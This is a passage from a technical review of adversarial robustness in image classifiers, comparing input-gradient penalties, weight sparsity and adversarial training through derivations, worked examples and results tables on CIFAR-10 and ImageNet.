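Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, argue that moderate sparsity improves robustness. They build on an earlier theorem that bounds the Lipschitz constant near a given input, averaged over random deletions of weights. For l-infinity attacks, the bound contains a product of layer norms much like *K*, and it falls as any layer becomes sparser. In practice, though, networks that keep 10% or less of their connections are extremely vulnerable to attack.

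Feng and colleagues attribute this loss of robustness to the condition number of the weight matrices, which is the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix can stretch an input. Extreme sparsity can set whole rows or columns to zero, which makes the ratio infinite. This explanation is incomplete, because the ratio also rises when the smallest stretch shrinks, which doesn't amplify any perturbation. Setting a row to zero, for example, cannot increase the largest row norm. A high condition number may therefore accompany the loss of robustness without directly causing it.

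Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism based on the row norms. The two 100-unit layers in the earlier table have the same overall size, with squared weights that sum to 1, but the largest row norm is 5 in the layer that concentrates its weights in four rows and 1 in the other. Such a concentrated layer is easy to compress, because an engineer can delete the 96 empty units, but it gives an attacker a few very sensitive directions to exploit.

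To test this, Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with a group lasso, a penalty that sets whole rows of weights to zero, while holding the overall size of each layer fixed. Accuracy under attack fell as the weights became more concentrated. It also fell as a share of clean accuracy, so worse classification in general does not fully explain the loss. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack overall, but the more concentrated networks still trailed the others by about as much as without it.

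Concentration also made the networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images. When Barsbey and colleagues increased the size of the weights without concentrating them, the networks became easier to fool with perturbations made for each image, but not with a universal perturbation. This fits the explanation, since a few dominant rows create weak directions that all the images share.

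If the overall size of the weights isn't fixed, the group lasso has two opposing effects on robustness. It shrinks the weights, which lowers the row norms, but it also concentrates them in fewer rows, which raises the largest row norm relative to the rest. In Barsbey and colleagues' tests, concentration eventually outweighed shrinkage as the penalty grew, and robustness fell. By the same reasoning, an l1 penalty on individual weights should improve robustness if it makes every row sparser, and reduce it if a few rows keep large weights or grow to make up for the weights removed.

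To limit the damage directly, Barsbey and colleagues also penalised differences in size among the largest 5% of each layer's filters, the convolutional counterpart of rows. They chose how much to prune from each layer according to how concentrated its weights were. Together, these changes helped adversarially trained networks keep more accuracy after pruning, both on clean images and under attack.

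## Penalising the input gradient: how it approximates adversarial training

The product of layer norms has to bound the gradient at every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like a photograph, so it is enormous in deep networks. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) reports products between 10¹² and 10²³ for image classifiers whose measured gradients at real images were roughly 10 or less. A gradient penalty uses these local gradients instead. It tracks the network's sensitivity around each training image much more closely, but gives no guarantee about the sensitivity even a short distance away.

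### The first-order estimate

Close to an image *x*, the loss is approximately a linear function of the perturbation:

$$L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta .$$

The gradient plays the part that the weights play in a linear classifier, so the attacker's best move is the FGSM step, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 .$$

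Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived this from the min-max problem for a family of norms, with the dual norm of the gradient as the penalty. They thought the l1 version looked unnatural because it does not treat all directions in the input space alike, and they ran most of their tests with the l2 version. The l2 version is close to a technique that Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on ordinary data.

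Finlay and colleagues show that the penalised loss and the loss after a one-step attack differ only by terms of order *ε*². For a smooth loss, halving a small budget *ε* cuts the difference to about a quarter. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, do the same calculation for training on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM-attacked images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. The attack raises the loss only on the attacked half, so this training corresponds to a gradient penalty with coefficient *ε*/2.

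They compared the gradient penalty with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one convolutional ReLU network with a gradient penalty, FGSM-attacked images or PGD-attacked images, varying *ε* for each method. Then they attacked all the networks with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. At equal *ε*, the penalised and FGSM-trained networks had nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the other two methods. At this small attack size, the first-order term accounted for most of the harm.

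The choice between the l1 and l2 norms made little difference once *ε* was rescaled. If the entries of the gradient behave like unrelated random numbers of similar size, the two norms are almost proportional, and measurements showed that they were. Penalising one therefore lowers the other.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the prediction by Goodfellow and colleagues that an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The l1 norm of the gradient grows only with the square root of that number, because standard methods for setting a network's initial weights make the weights smaller when a unit has more inputs. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many colour values as a 32 by 32 image, so the norm starts out about 7 times as large. Their theorem covers ReLU networks before training. In tests on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the growth persisted after ordinary training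 and disappeared under strong enough PGD training.

They observed that, as training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Any method that acts on gradients at training images may therefore fail to reduce them at test images.

### Training through the gradient

One training step with a gradient penalty goes like this:

1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute the loss.
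2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the images, as in the first step of an attack.
3. Add up the absolute values of each image's gradient, multiply by the coefficient and add the result to the loss.
4. Differentiate this total with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights.

Adversarial training treats the perturbation as a constant when updating the weights. Step 4 must instead treat the gradient from step 2 as a function of the weights, because the aim is to make that gradient smaller. The software therefore has to differentiate through both step 1 and step 2, which is why the technique is usually called double backpropagation.

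Logistic regression shows what the extra derivative does. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −*p* *y* *w*, and its l1 norm is *p*‖*w*‖₁. Training can reduce this norm by shrinking the weights or by making the model more confident in the correct label. In the earlier example with *w* = (2, −1, 0.5), *x* = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), a margin of 1.2 and *ε* = 0.1, *p* is 0.231. The penalty pulls the first weight towards zero by 0.023 through ‖*w*‖₁ and pushes it away from zero by 0.037 through *p*. The net effect is to make this weight larger, whereas an l1 weight penalty would only shrink it. The rise in loss under the exact worst-case attack has a similar effect, with a net push away from zero of 0.011, compared with 0.014 for the gradient penalty.

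Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid double backpropagation with a finite difference. They compute the sign of the input gradient, move the image a short distance in that direction, and divide the rise in loss by the distance. The direction then counts as a constant, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. Suppose that every coordinate moves by *h*, and write *s* for the signs of the gradient. The unsquared version of the penalised loss is

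$$L(x)+\epsilon\,\frac{L(x+hs)-L(x)}{h}.$$

When *h* is very small, the formula gives the gradient penalty. When *h* equals *ε*, the two copies of *L*(*x*) cancel, leaving *L*(*x* + *εs*), which is FGSM training. The two methods therefore differ only in the distance over which they measure the slope.

### The gradient penalty as a lower bound

For a linear model with the logistic loss, the gradient penalty and the weight penalty lie on opposite sides of the true rise in loss. The attack lowers the margin by *ε*‖*w*‖₁. The logistic loss is a convex function of the margin, so its curve never falls below any of its tangents. The gradient penalty follows the tangent at the current margin, and so it can't overestimate the rise. The weight penalty is the upper bound derived earlier:

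$$\epsilon\,p\,\|w\|_1\;\le\;\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\epsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

The table adds the gradient penalty to the earlier comparison, in which *ε* is 0.1.

| Margin | Gradient penalty | True rise in loss | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0023 | 0.0028 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.081 | 0.093 | 0.35 |
| −3 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.35 |

Both the gradient penalty and the true rise in loss shrink as the model becomes confident. Lyu and colleagues consider this an advantage because the penalty does not constrain the model where no constraint is needed.

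With a larger budget, the lower bound approximates the adversarial loss poorly. At *ε* = 0.5, the attack on the example with margin 1.2 overturns the prediction and raises the loss by 0.742, but the gradient penalty adds only 0.405. Training can also reduce the penalty without making the model more robust. Doubling all the weights leaves the certified radius unchanged and raises the exact adversarial loss from 1.005 to 1.387, but it lowers the penalised loss from 0.668 to 0.378. If a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights drives the penalised loss to zero at any budget, because *p* shrinks faster than the norm grows. The same scaling drives the adversarial loss to zero only when every certified radius exceeds *ε*.

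One way to stop the fading is to penalise the gradients of the class scores, which do not shrink when the model becomes confident. In *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) used the sum of these gradients' l1 norms as the penalty and tested it on MNIST with three ReLU networks. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 50 increased accuracy from 23% to 45% on the best network and from 3% to 6% on the worst. Accuracy on clean digits hardly changed. Seck and colleagues concluded that the penalty helps but is not enough on its own, and FGSM is a weak test of robustness.

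### Curvature within the budget

In a deep network the loss is not a convex function of the input, so the gradient penalty is no longer a reliable lower bound. It can miss in either direction, depending on how the loss curves between the image and the edge of the allowed region. The next term in the expansion, for a smooth loss, is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta ,$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. This term grows with the square of the budget. A network can have a small gradient at the image and still be easy to fool if the gradient grows quickly nearby.

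Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this in their ImageNet transformers. In the table, curvature is the most *H* can stretch a vector of length 1. For the linearity error, they take two randomly perturbed copies of an image and use a straight line between the losses at the two copies to estimate the loss at a point between them. The error is the average squared difference between this estimate and the actual loss. All three figures vary greatly from image to image.

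| Training | l2 norm of gradient | Curvature | Linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | 0.0036 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.000019 |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.000008 |

The penalty acts only on the input gradient, yet it reduced the curvature by a factor of about a million, almost exactly as much as adversarial training did. The two robust networks are similar at the clean image, but the penalised network's gradient and curvature grow faster along the path of an attack. Its loss is lower than the adversarially trained network's very close to the image and higher further out. This fits how the networks were trained, since the penalty is computed only at the clean image, while PGD visits points near the edge of the perturbation budget.

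Measuring the loss further out is risky if training uses only a single step. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a transformer with FGSM from random starting points, and it collapsed partway through the 100 epochs (passes through the training data). By epoch 57 it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but fewer than 10% under PGD with 100 steps. The network had probably learned to make the loss low where the single large step lands and high elsewhere. In principle, a network could keep a gradient penalty low in much the same way, without becoming robust, by making the loss flat only at the training images, but this did not happen in their runs. *SORA* (2026) describes one attempt to repair the single-step attack, ZeroGrad, which ignores the smallest gradient entries, and notes that it is very sensitive to the cut-off.

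### Kinks and smooth activations

ReLU networks have no curvature in the ordinary sense. They consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the slope jumps. Suppose that a network's margin depends on one input coordinate as

$$m(x)=1-100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01).$$

At *x* = 0 the margin is 1 and its gradient is zero, so a gradient penalty adds nothing to the loss. But the margin starts to fall steeply at *x* = 0.01, reaches zero at 0.02 and is −1 at 0.03. Finlay and Oberman warn that a small gradient in a ReLU network doesn't guarantee that the loss stays small nearby. A gradient-based attack can also fail here, because it has no slope to follow at *x* = 0.

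Kinks also interfere with training. In the example, the obvious fix is to move the kink further from the image. But the gradient at *x* = 0 is zero wherever the kink lies to the right of the image, so the penalty does nothing to move it. If the kink crosses to the left of the image, the gradient jumps to −100. Step 4 of training relies on derivatives of the penalty, which can't be used to predict this jump.

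A smooth activation function removes both problems. Softplus, ln(1 + e^(*αz*))/*α*, looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, which gets sharper as *α* increases. With *α* = 100, the margin in the example already has a slope of −26.9 at *x* = 0. The penalty now reflects the danger, and it falls gradually as the corner moves away.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested how much this matters with ResNet-50, a convolutional network that normally uses ReLU. They replaced the ReLUs in a trained network with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions common in recent models. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained each version, including the ReLU one to keep the comparison fair. They then trained one copy of each with the gradient penalty and another with PGD-3, for 50 epochs with the same basic recipe. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

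| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU added 1 percentage point to adversarial training and 23 to the gradient penalty. With smooth activations, the penalty came within about 3 points of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the penalty is a function of gradients, which jump in a ReLU network, so a small step against the derivative may not lower it. The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.9% supports this explanation. If flat spots in the loss had only masked the network's weaknesses, it should still have classified clean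 images well, but it failed to learn the task at the required penalty strength.

They also found that the choice of optimiser could ruin training even in smooth networks. The gradient norm changes drastically in the first few epochs, so they recommend a low starting learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. In their runs, they raised the penalty's coefficient gradually over the first five epochs. With a non-adaptive optimiser or a higher starting rate, accuracy crashed at the penalty strengths needed to rival adversarial training. They suggest this may also help explain why earlier work on gradient penalties had so little success.

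The penalty can still be useful with ReLU, as the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show. Finlay and Oberman also used ReLUs on CIFAR-10, with a penalty on the squared l1 norm. Under their strongest attacks at 2/255, the penalised network classified 81.5% of images correctly, against 83.2% for the best adversarially trained one. At 8/255 the figures were 41.3% and 54.0%. The gap is expected to widen with the budget because the approximation holds only near the image. It isn't clear whether training stayed stable because these networks were smaller than ResNet-50, because their task was easier, or because Finlay and Oberman computed the penalty differently, using a finite difference.

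A smoother activation function does not always make a network more robust. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the sharpness of the corner in softplus and two related families of functions. They measured sharpness by the largest second derivative, which is *α*/4 for softplus and infinite for ReLU. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when this value was between 4 and 10, across several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Lower values left the networks too close to linear, and higher values seemed to make them generalise worse. They ran each setting only once.

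The second derivative peaks at 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GeLU, so both are much smoother than activations in this range. Yu and colleagues did not try gradient penalties. Their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, but a gradient penalty also depends on its curvature with respect to the image, so the best range for a gradient penalty may well be different.

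### What turns a small gradient into a proof

A small gradient becomes a guarantee if something also limits how wrong the linear approximation can be. Finlay and Oberman define *ω*(*ε*) as the largest amount by which the margin can fall below its linear prediction, over all inputs and all perturbations within the budget. The attacker can lower the linear prediction by at most *ε* times the l1 norm of the margin's gradient, and the approximation error can lower the margin by at most *ω*(*ε*) more. A correct prediction is therefore safe if

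$$m(x)\;>\;\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1+\omega(\epsilon).$$

For a linear classifier, *ω* is zero and the condition reduces to the earlier certificate *m* > *ε*‖*w*‖₁. A robust network needs a large margin, a small gradient and a small error *ω*. Shrinking the gradient alone may not improve robustness, because scaling down the class scores shrinks the gradient and the margin by the same factor.

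The certificate can fail on a safe prediction, as the kinked function above shows. At *x* = 0 the margin is 1 and the gradient is zero. With a budget of 0.015, the worst perturbation lowers the margin to 0.5, so the prediction is safe. But the certificate uses *ω*(0.015) = 1.5 for every input, which is how much the margin would fall for an input right at the edge of the kink. This is more than the margin of 1, so the certificate cannot confirm that the prediction is safe.

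The larger difficulty is computing *ω*, which nobody can do exactly for any but the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling perturbed images and extrapolating to the largest error they might have missed. The result is therefore an estimate of robustness, and it was wrong in their own tests. For a network with a weak gradient penalty, the condition appeared to certify 80.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, but the network classified only 75.1% correctly under attack. If the certificate were valid, at least 80.6% would have remained correct. With a stronger penalty, the figures at 8/255 were 44.7% and 41.3%. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the estimate fails on some images.

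A limit on the error would also make the penalty an upper bound during training. Finlay and Oberman consider an attacker with no fixed budget who pays a cost of ‖*δ*‖²/(2*τ*), so that larger perturbations cost more and a larger *τ* makes them cheaper. If the loss is smooth, its curvature never exceeds *C*, and *τC* is below 1, then the most the attacker can achieve after paying is

$$L(x)+\frac{\tau}{2(1-\tau C)}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1^2 .$$

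This is why they penalise the square of the norm. As the curvature limit approaches 1/*τ*, the coefficient needed for a guarantee grows without bound. In practice they choose the coefficient by experiment instead of computing *C*, so they give up the guarantee. Their ReLU networks also don't meet the smoothness condition.

### From adversarial training back to gradient norms

Theorists have also started from adversarial training and asked what it implicitly penalises. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann study the network's Jacobian, a matrix in which each row is the gradient of one class score with respect to the input. The Jacobian's operator norm is the largest change in the scores that a perturbation of size 1 can cause, under the linear approximation. If the perturbation is measured by its l-infinity norm and the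 change in the scores by the largest change in any one score, the operator norm is the largest l1 norm of a row.

They prove that training with PGD is then equivalent to adding the operator norm to the loss, under three conditions:

- The budget is so small that no ReLU switches on or off anywhere in the allowed region.
- PGD takes infinitely large steps before returning to the allowed region, so that only the latest gradient matters.
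- The attack tries to change the class scores as much as possible, instead of raising the cross-entropy loss.

The first condition makes the network exactly linear within the budget, which is unrealistic for typical budgets. Roth and colleagues found that the equivalence still holds approximately well beyond the range where this condition is met, because both kinds of training enlarge the region around each image in which few units switch. They tested an l2 version on CIFAR-10, with coefficients chosen to give the same clean accuracy. Networks with the operator-norm penalty were as robust as adversarially trained ones. A penalty on the norms of the separate layers, the kind covered in the previous section, hardly helped.

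They argue that this also explains why a gradient penalty can't fully replace PGD. Each PGD step sends a signal forward and then backward through the network, and repeated steps bring the attack closer to the most sensitive direction. A gradient penalty makes only one backward pass, in a direction set by the loss at the clean image. That direction depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes and may give too little weight to the most dangerous one.

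This can happen even if the class scores are linear. Suppose that the correct class leads class B by 2 and class C by 4, and that the corresponding weight differences have l1 norms of 1 and 10. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reduce the lead over B by at most 0.5, but can reduce the lead over C by 5, which is enough for C to overtake the correct class. At the clean input, however, C has a probability of only 1.6%, so its weights contribute little to the gradient of the loss. The gradient penalty is therefore at most 0.14, while the attack raises the loss by at least 1.17. PGD does better because C's weights contribute more to the gradient as C's probability rises during the attack.

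The gap in accuracy under attack between the gradient penalty and adversarial training depends on the network and the budget. In the ImageNet transformers, the gradient penalty reaches most of PGD-3's accuracy under attack, so a single backward pass approximates adversarial training better there than Roth and colleagues expected.

A more recent theorem does not require the network to be linear within the budget, but it makes other assumptions. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, by Lunk and colleagues, studies a close relative of adversarial training for two classes. This variant takes the ordinary average loss and adds the furthest that an attacker can push the network's score in the wrong direction, averaged over the training examples. It equals adversarial training only for special choices of loss. The objective also includes weight decay, a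 penalty on the squares of the weights. Lunk and colleagues then let the amount of data and the width of the network grow without limit while the budget shrinks to zero.

In this limit, the networks that minimise the objective approach a classifier with the lowest possible average loss on the whole population. There may be many such classifiers, for instance because there are regions where either label is equally likely. The theorem shows that training selects one that minimises

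$$\text{average of }\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_1\;+\;\alpha\times\text{(a measure of the size of the weights)},$$

where *f* is the network's score and *α* is the limiting ratio of the weight-decay coefficient to the budget. The l1 norm appears here as the dual of the l-infinity norm that limits the attacks.

The theorem assumes that:

- The network has a single hidden layer of ReLUs.
- The loss has a bounded slope, as cross-entropy does, and always giving the same answer is not optimal.
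- The inputs come from a bounded region, their density is continuous for each class, and no part of the region is free of data.
- A network of this kind, possibly infinitely wide, attains the lowest possible loss.
- The budget shrinks slowly compared with the growth of the data and the width, and the weight decay shrinks at the same rate as the budget.

For example, the width can equal the number of examples *n*, with the budget and the weight decay both equal to *n*^(−1/3). The budget then falls from 0.1 with 1,000 examples to 0.01 with a million. Because the budget shrinks to zero as *n* grows, the theorem describes which of several equally accurate classifiers adversarial training selects, not how it trades clean accuracy for robustness at a fixed budget such as 8/255. The theorem also concerns the best possible networks, which gradient descent may not find.

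Lunk and colleagues expect, but have not proved, a similar result for standard adversarial training, with the gradient of the loss in place of the gradient of the score. Their experiments on much deeper networks are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, even a small training budget that barely affected clean accuracy considerably lowered the average l1 norm of the input gradients. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average l1 norm of the loss gradient of 3,013 in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 in an adversarially trained one. In an adversarially trained transformer, the average was 11 on images where a PGD attack failed and 76 on those where it succeeded.

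## Accuracy under attack: gradient penalties and adversarial training compared

Gradient penalties and adversarial training can produce networks that behave nearly the same at clean images but differently farther from them, so the two methods should be compared by their accuracy under strong attacks. The penalty's best result is on ImageNet, where its accuracy under attack is about 4.5 percentage points lower than adversarial training's.

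### The ImageNet comparison

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained one base-size Swin Transformer (Swin-B) with the gradient penalty and another with PGD-3 at 4/255. Both started from a public network pretrained on clean ImageNet images and trained for another 100 epochs. A few settings differed between the two runs, including the learning rate, which was lower for the gradient-penalty run. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets.

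| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At an attack budget of 4/255, the penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy, although it was trained without attacked images. The accuracy gap roughly triples from 1/255 to 2/255 and almost quadruples from 2/255 to 4/255. This fits the theory, because the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the budget.

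A stronger penalty narrows the gap only a little. The penalty is the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts at 4/255. The objective multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2, so relative to the loss, the weighted penalty equals the predicted rise at 6/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained the finished network for 30 more epochs with other coefficients. The best setting, 0.6 for the loss and 1.4 for the penalty, is equivalent to using the predicted rise at 9.3/255. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%. Both figures are below those of the adversarially trained network.

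For larger budgets they used PGD with 100 steps, because running AutoAttack many times would have taken too much compute. The accuracy gap between the two methods widened with the budget but stayed below 10 points even at 32/255. Up to 12/255, the penalised network's accuracy was still about a hundred times the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

The adversarial baseline is good for this architecture. A public Swin-B that other researchers trained with the same recipe scores 56.16% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the network in the table. But the baseline was trained only at 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training with a smaller budget might have a larger lead at 1/255 and 2/255. They also don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the 0.4-point gap at 1/255 may be due to chance.

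One extra epoch with the penalty applied to attacked images raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.12% to 56.49% and lowered its clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%. The penalty may add a little to adversarial training, but a difference of 0.4 points from one run is weak evidence.

Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noticed that robust networks have large gradients mostly along the edges in an image, where brightness or colour changes abruptly. They trained another Swin-B to align the gradients of its class scores with these edges, without penalising the gradients' size. Its clean accuracy was 76.80%. Under attack at 4/255, it reached 35.02%, well below the l1 penalty's 51.58% but above the ordinary network's zero.

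### Checks for gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within the budget but the network's gradients do not help an attacker find them. The kinked function in the previous section is an example. A masked network does well against PGD but poorly against a better attack. Yu and colleagues recount that many early defences turned out to depend on masking. A gradient penalty could easily cause masking, because it trains the network to have small gradients at the points where attacks usually begin.

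The attack used for testing can change the measured accuracy considerably. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies networks trained with single-step attacks on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, one variant's accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. A network trained with plain FGSM had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack.

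Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the penalised Swin-B, all at 4/255 except the one that varied the budget:

- They attacked the adversarially trained network with PGD and showed the resulting images to the penalised network, which classified 63.59% correctly. A direct PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 54%. If masking had blocked the direct attack, the borrowed images might well have done more damage.
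- They doubled the number of steps in all of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, from 100 to 200. The success rate rose by 0.02 percentage points, so the attacks had already converged.
- They added two more attacks to AutoAttack, including one with a different loss. These raised the success rate by 0.08 points.
- They increased the budget and saw accuracy fall smoothly to zero. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses the same test. At 128/255 an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey, so a network that still scored well would mean that the attack was broken.

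*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate an AutoAttack score, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients. The penalised Swin-B's accuracy was only about 2.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, compared with a drop of almost 9 points for the single-step network above.

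These checks make masking an unlikely explanation for most of the penalised network's accuracy, but they can't rule out that a better attack would lower it. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists a few defences whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated. One network with a special sparsifying operation scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowered this to 73.10%. Another, with a component based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker used adversarial images from a related network. Both networks have unusual parts that can interfere with an attacker's gradients. A penalised Swin-B has no such parts, because the penalty is used only during training.

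### Tests on other networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar gap, of about 3 points, on ResNet-50 with smooth activations. They also trained a PreActResNet-18, a much smaller convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. The penalised network scored 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the adversarially trained one scored 42.05%. Clean accuracy was 77.74% with the penalty and 69.81% with adversarial training, so the penalty seems to offer a good trade-off.

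The baseline makes this result less impressive. RobustBench lists two PreActResNet-18 networks from 2020 whose developers aimed for fast adversarial training. One classifies 83.34% of clean images correctly and 43.21% under AutoAttack, and the other scores 79.84% and 43.93%. Both beat the penalised network on both measures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also leave their baseline's training budget unclear, because they label it 4/255 in a comparison they otherwise describe as using 8/255. If the label is right, they trained the baseline against attacks half as large as those in the test.

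Evidence from other research groups would help, but benchmarks of training methods do not always include gradient penalties. For *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks on seven data sets with 13 methods. Six of the methods are forms of adversarial training, and none of the 13 penalises the input gradient. The paper describes adversarial training as the most common and effective empirical way to improve robustness against worst-case attacks.

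*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) adds a penalty based on a low-rank approximation of the network's behaviour rather than on the gradient. With fixed coefficients and a standard optimiser, the penalty improved robustness but reduced accuracy on clean test data by 1–2%. The method needed more tuning than ordinary training, including adjusting the penalty's coefficient at every step to keep the penalty on the same scale as the loss.

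### The earlier record on CIFAR-10

Before the ImageNet result, researchers had good reasons to consider gradient penalties inferior. Finlay and Oberman made one of the more careful comparisons in 2019, using ResNeXt-34, a ReLU network. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images with PGD and three other methods that can succeed where gradients mislead PGD, including the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any of the four attacks found. They trained the adversarial networks with seven-step PGD and the others with a penalty on the squared l1 norm of the input gradient.

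| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |
| Gradient penalty, coefficient 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Gradient penalty, coefficient 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |

Finlay and Oberman described adversarial training as about 5% better than their best penalised networks. That is roughly the gap, under attack at 8/255, between the network with the stronger penalty and the one adversarially trained at 2/255. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 led the same penalised network by 12.7 points under that attack, but its clean accuracy was 7 points lower. The network trained at 2/255 beat both penalised networks in every column, so on these figures someone who cared only about accuracy had no reason to choose the penalty.

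In the table, training at 2/255 instead of 8/255 raised accuracy at 2/255 by 6 points and clean accuracy by 10 points. On ImageNet, a Swin-B adversarially trained at 1/255 or 2/255 could have a similar advantage over the one trained at 4/255, and the gradient penalty might then no longer nearly match adversarial training at the smaller budgets.

All these tests predate AutoAttack, so their accuracy figures may be somewhat high. Mądry and colleagues' original adversarially trained network scores 44.04% on RobustBench at 8/255, while Finlay and Oberman's version of the same training scored 54.0% in the earlier tests. The networks differ, so the difference in attacks may explain only part of the gap.

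The other source of distrust was gradient masking. Finlay and Oberman wrote that earlier defences based on small gradients had failed because of it, and that researchers had become sceptical of the whole approach. They gave defensive distillation as an example. One form of it raises the "temperature" of the network's output, which divides all the class scores by a constant. This shrinks the gradients without making the network more robust.

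*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, from 2020, regularises the matrix of gradients of the class scores. On RobustBench, its network classifies 93.79% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 0.26% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Related penalties have done better. A 2019 method that limits the curvature of the loss scores 38.50%. Another 2019 method, which penalises departures of the loss from a straight line, scores 52.84%, close to the 53.08% of a leading form of adversarial training at the time. However, this second method searches the allowed region for the worst departure, an attack-like step that a plain gradient penalty avoids.

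The trouble that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had with ReLU probably doesn't fully explain this record, because Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks trained without difficulty and were still less accurate under attack than adversarially trained networks.

### Weight decay on a small network

Galloway and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 experiment that favoured weight penalties. They trained a four-layer convolutional network of 185,000 weights with l2 weight decay and compared it with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 250 times as many weights. They attacked both networks with 20 steps of PGD at budgets up to 128/255.

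The large, adversarially trained network was more accurate than the small one at attack budgets up to about 40/255, including the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The small network was more accurate at larger budgets, but neither network had much accuracy left by that point.

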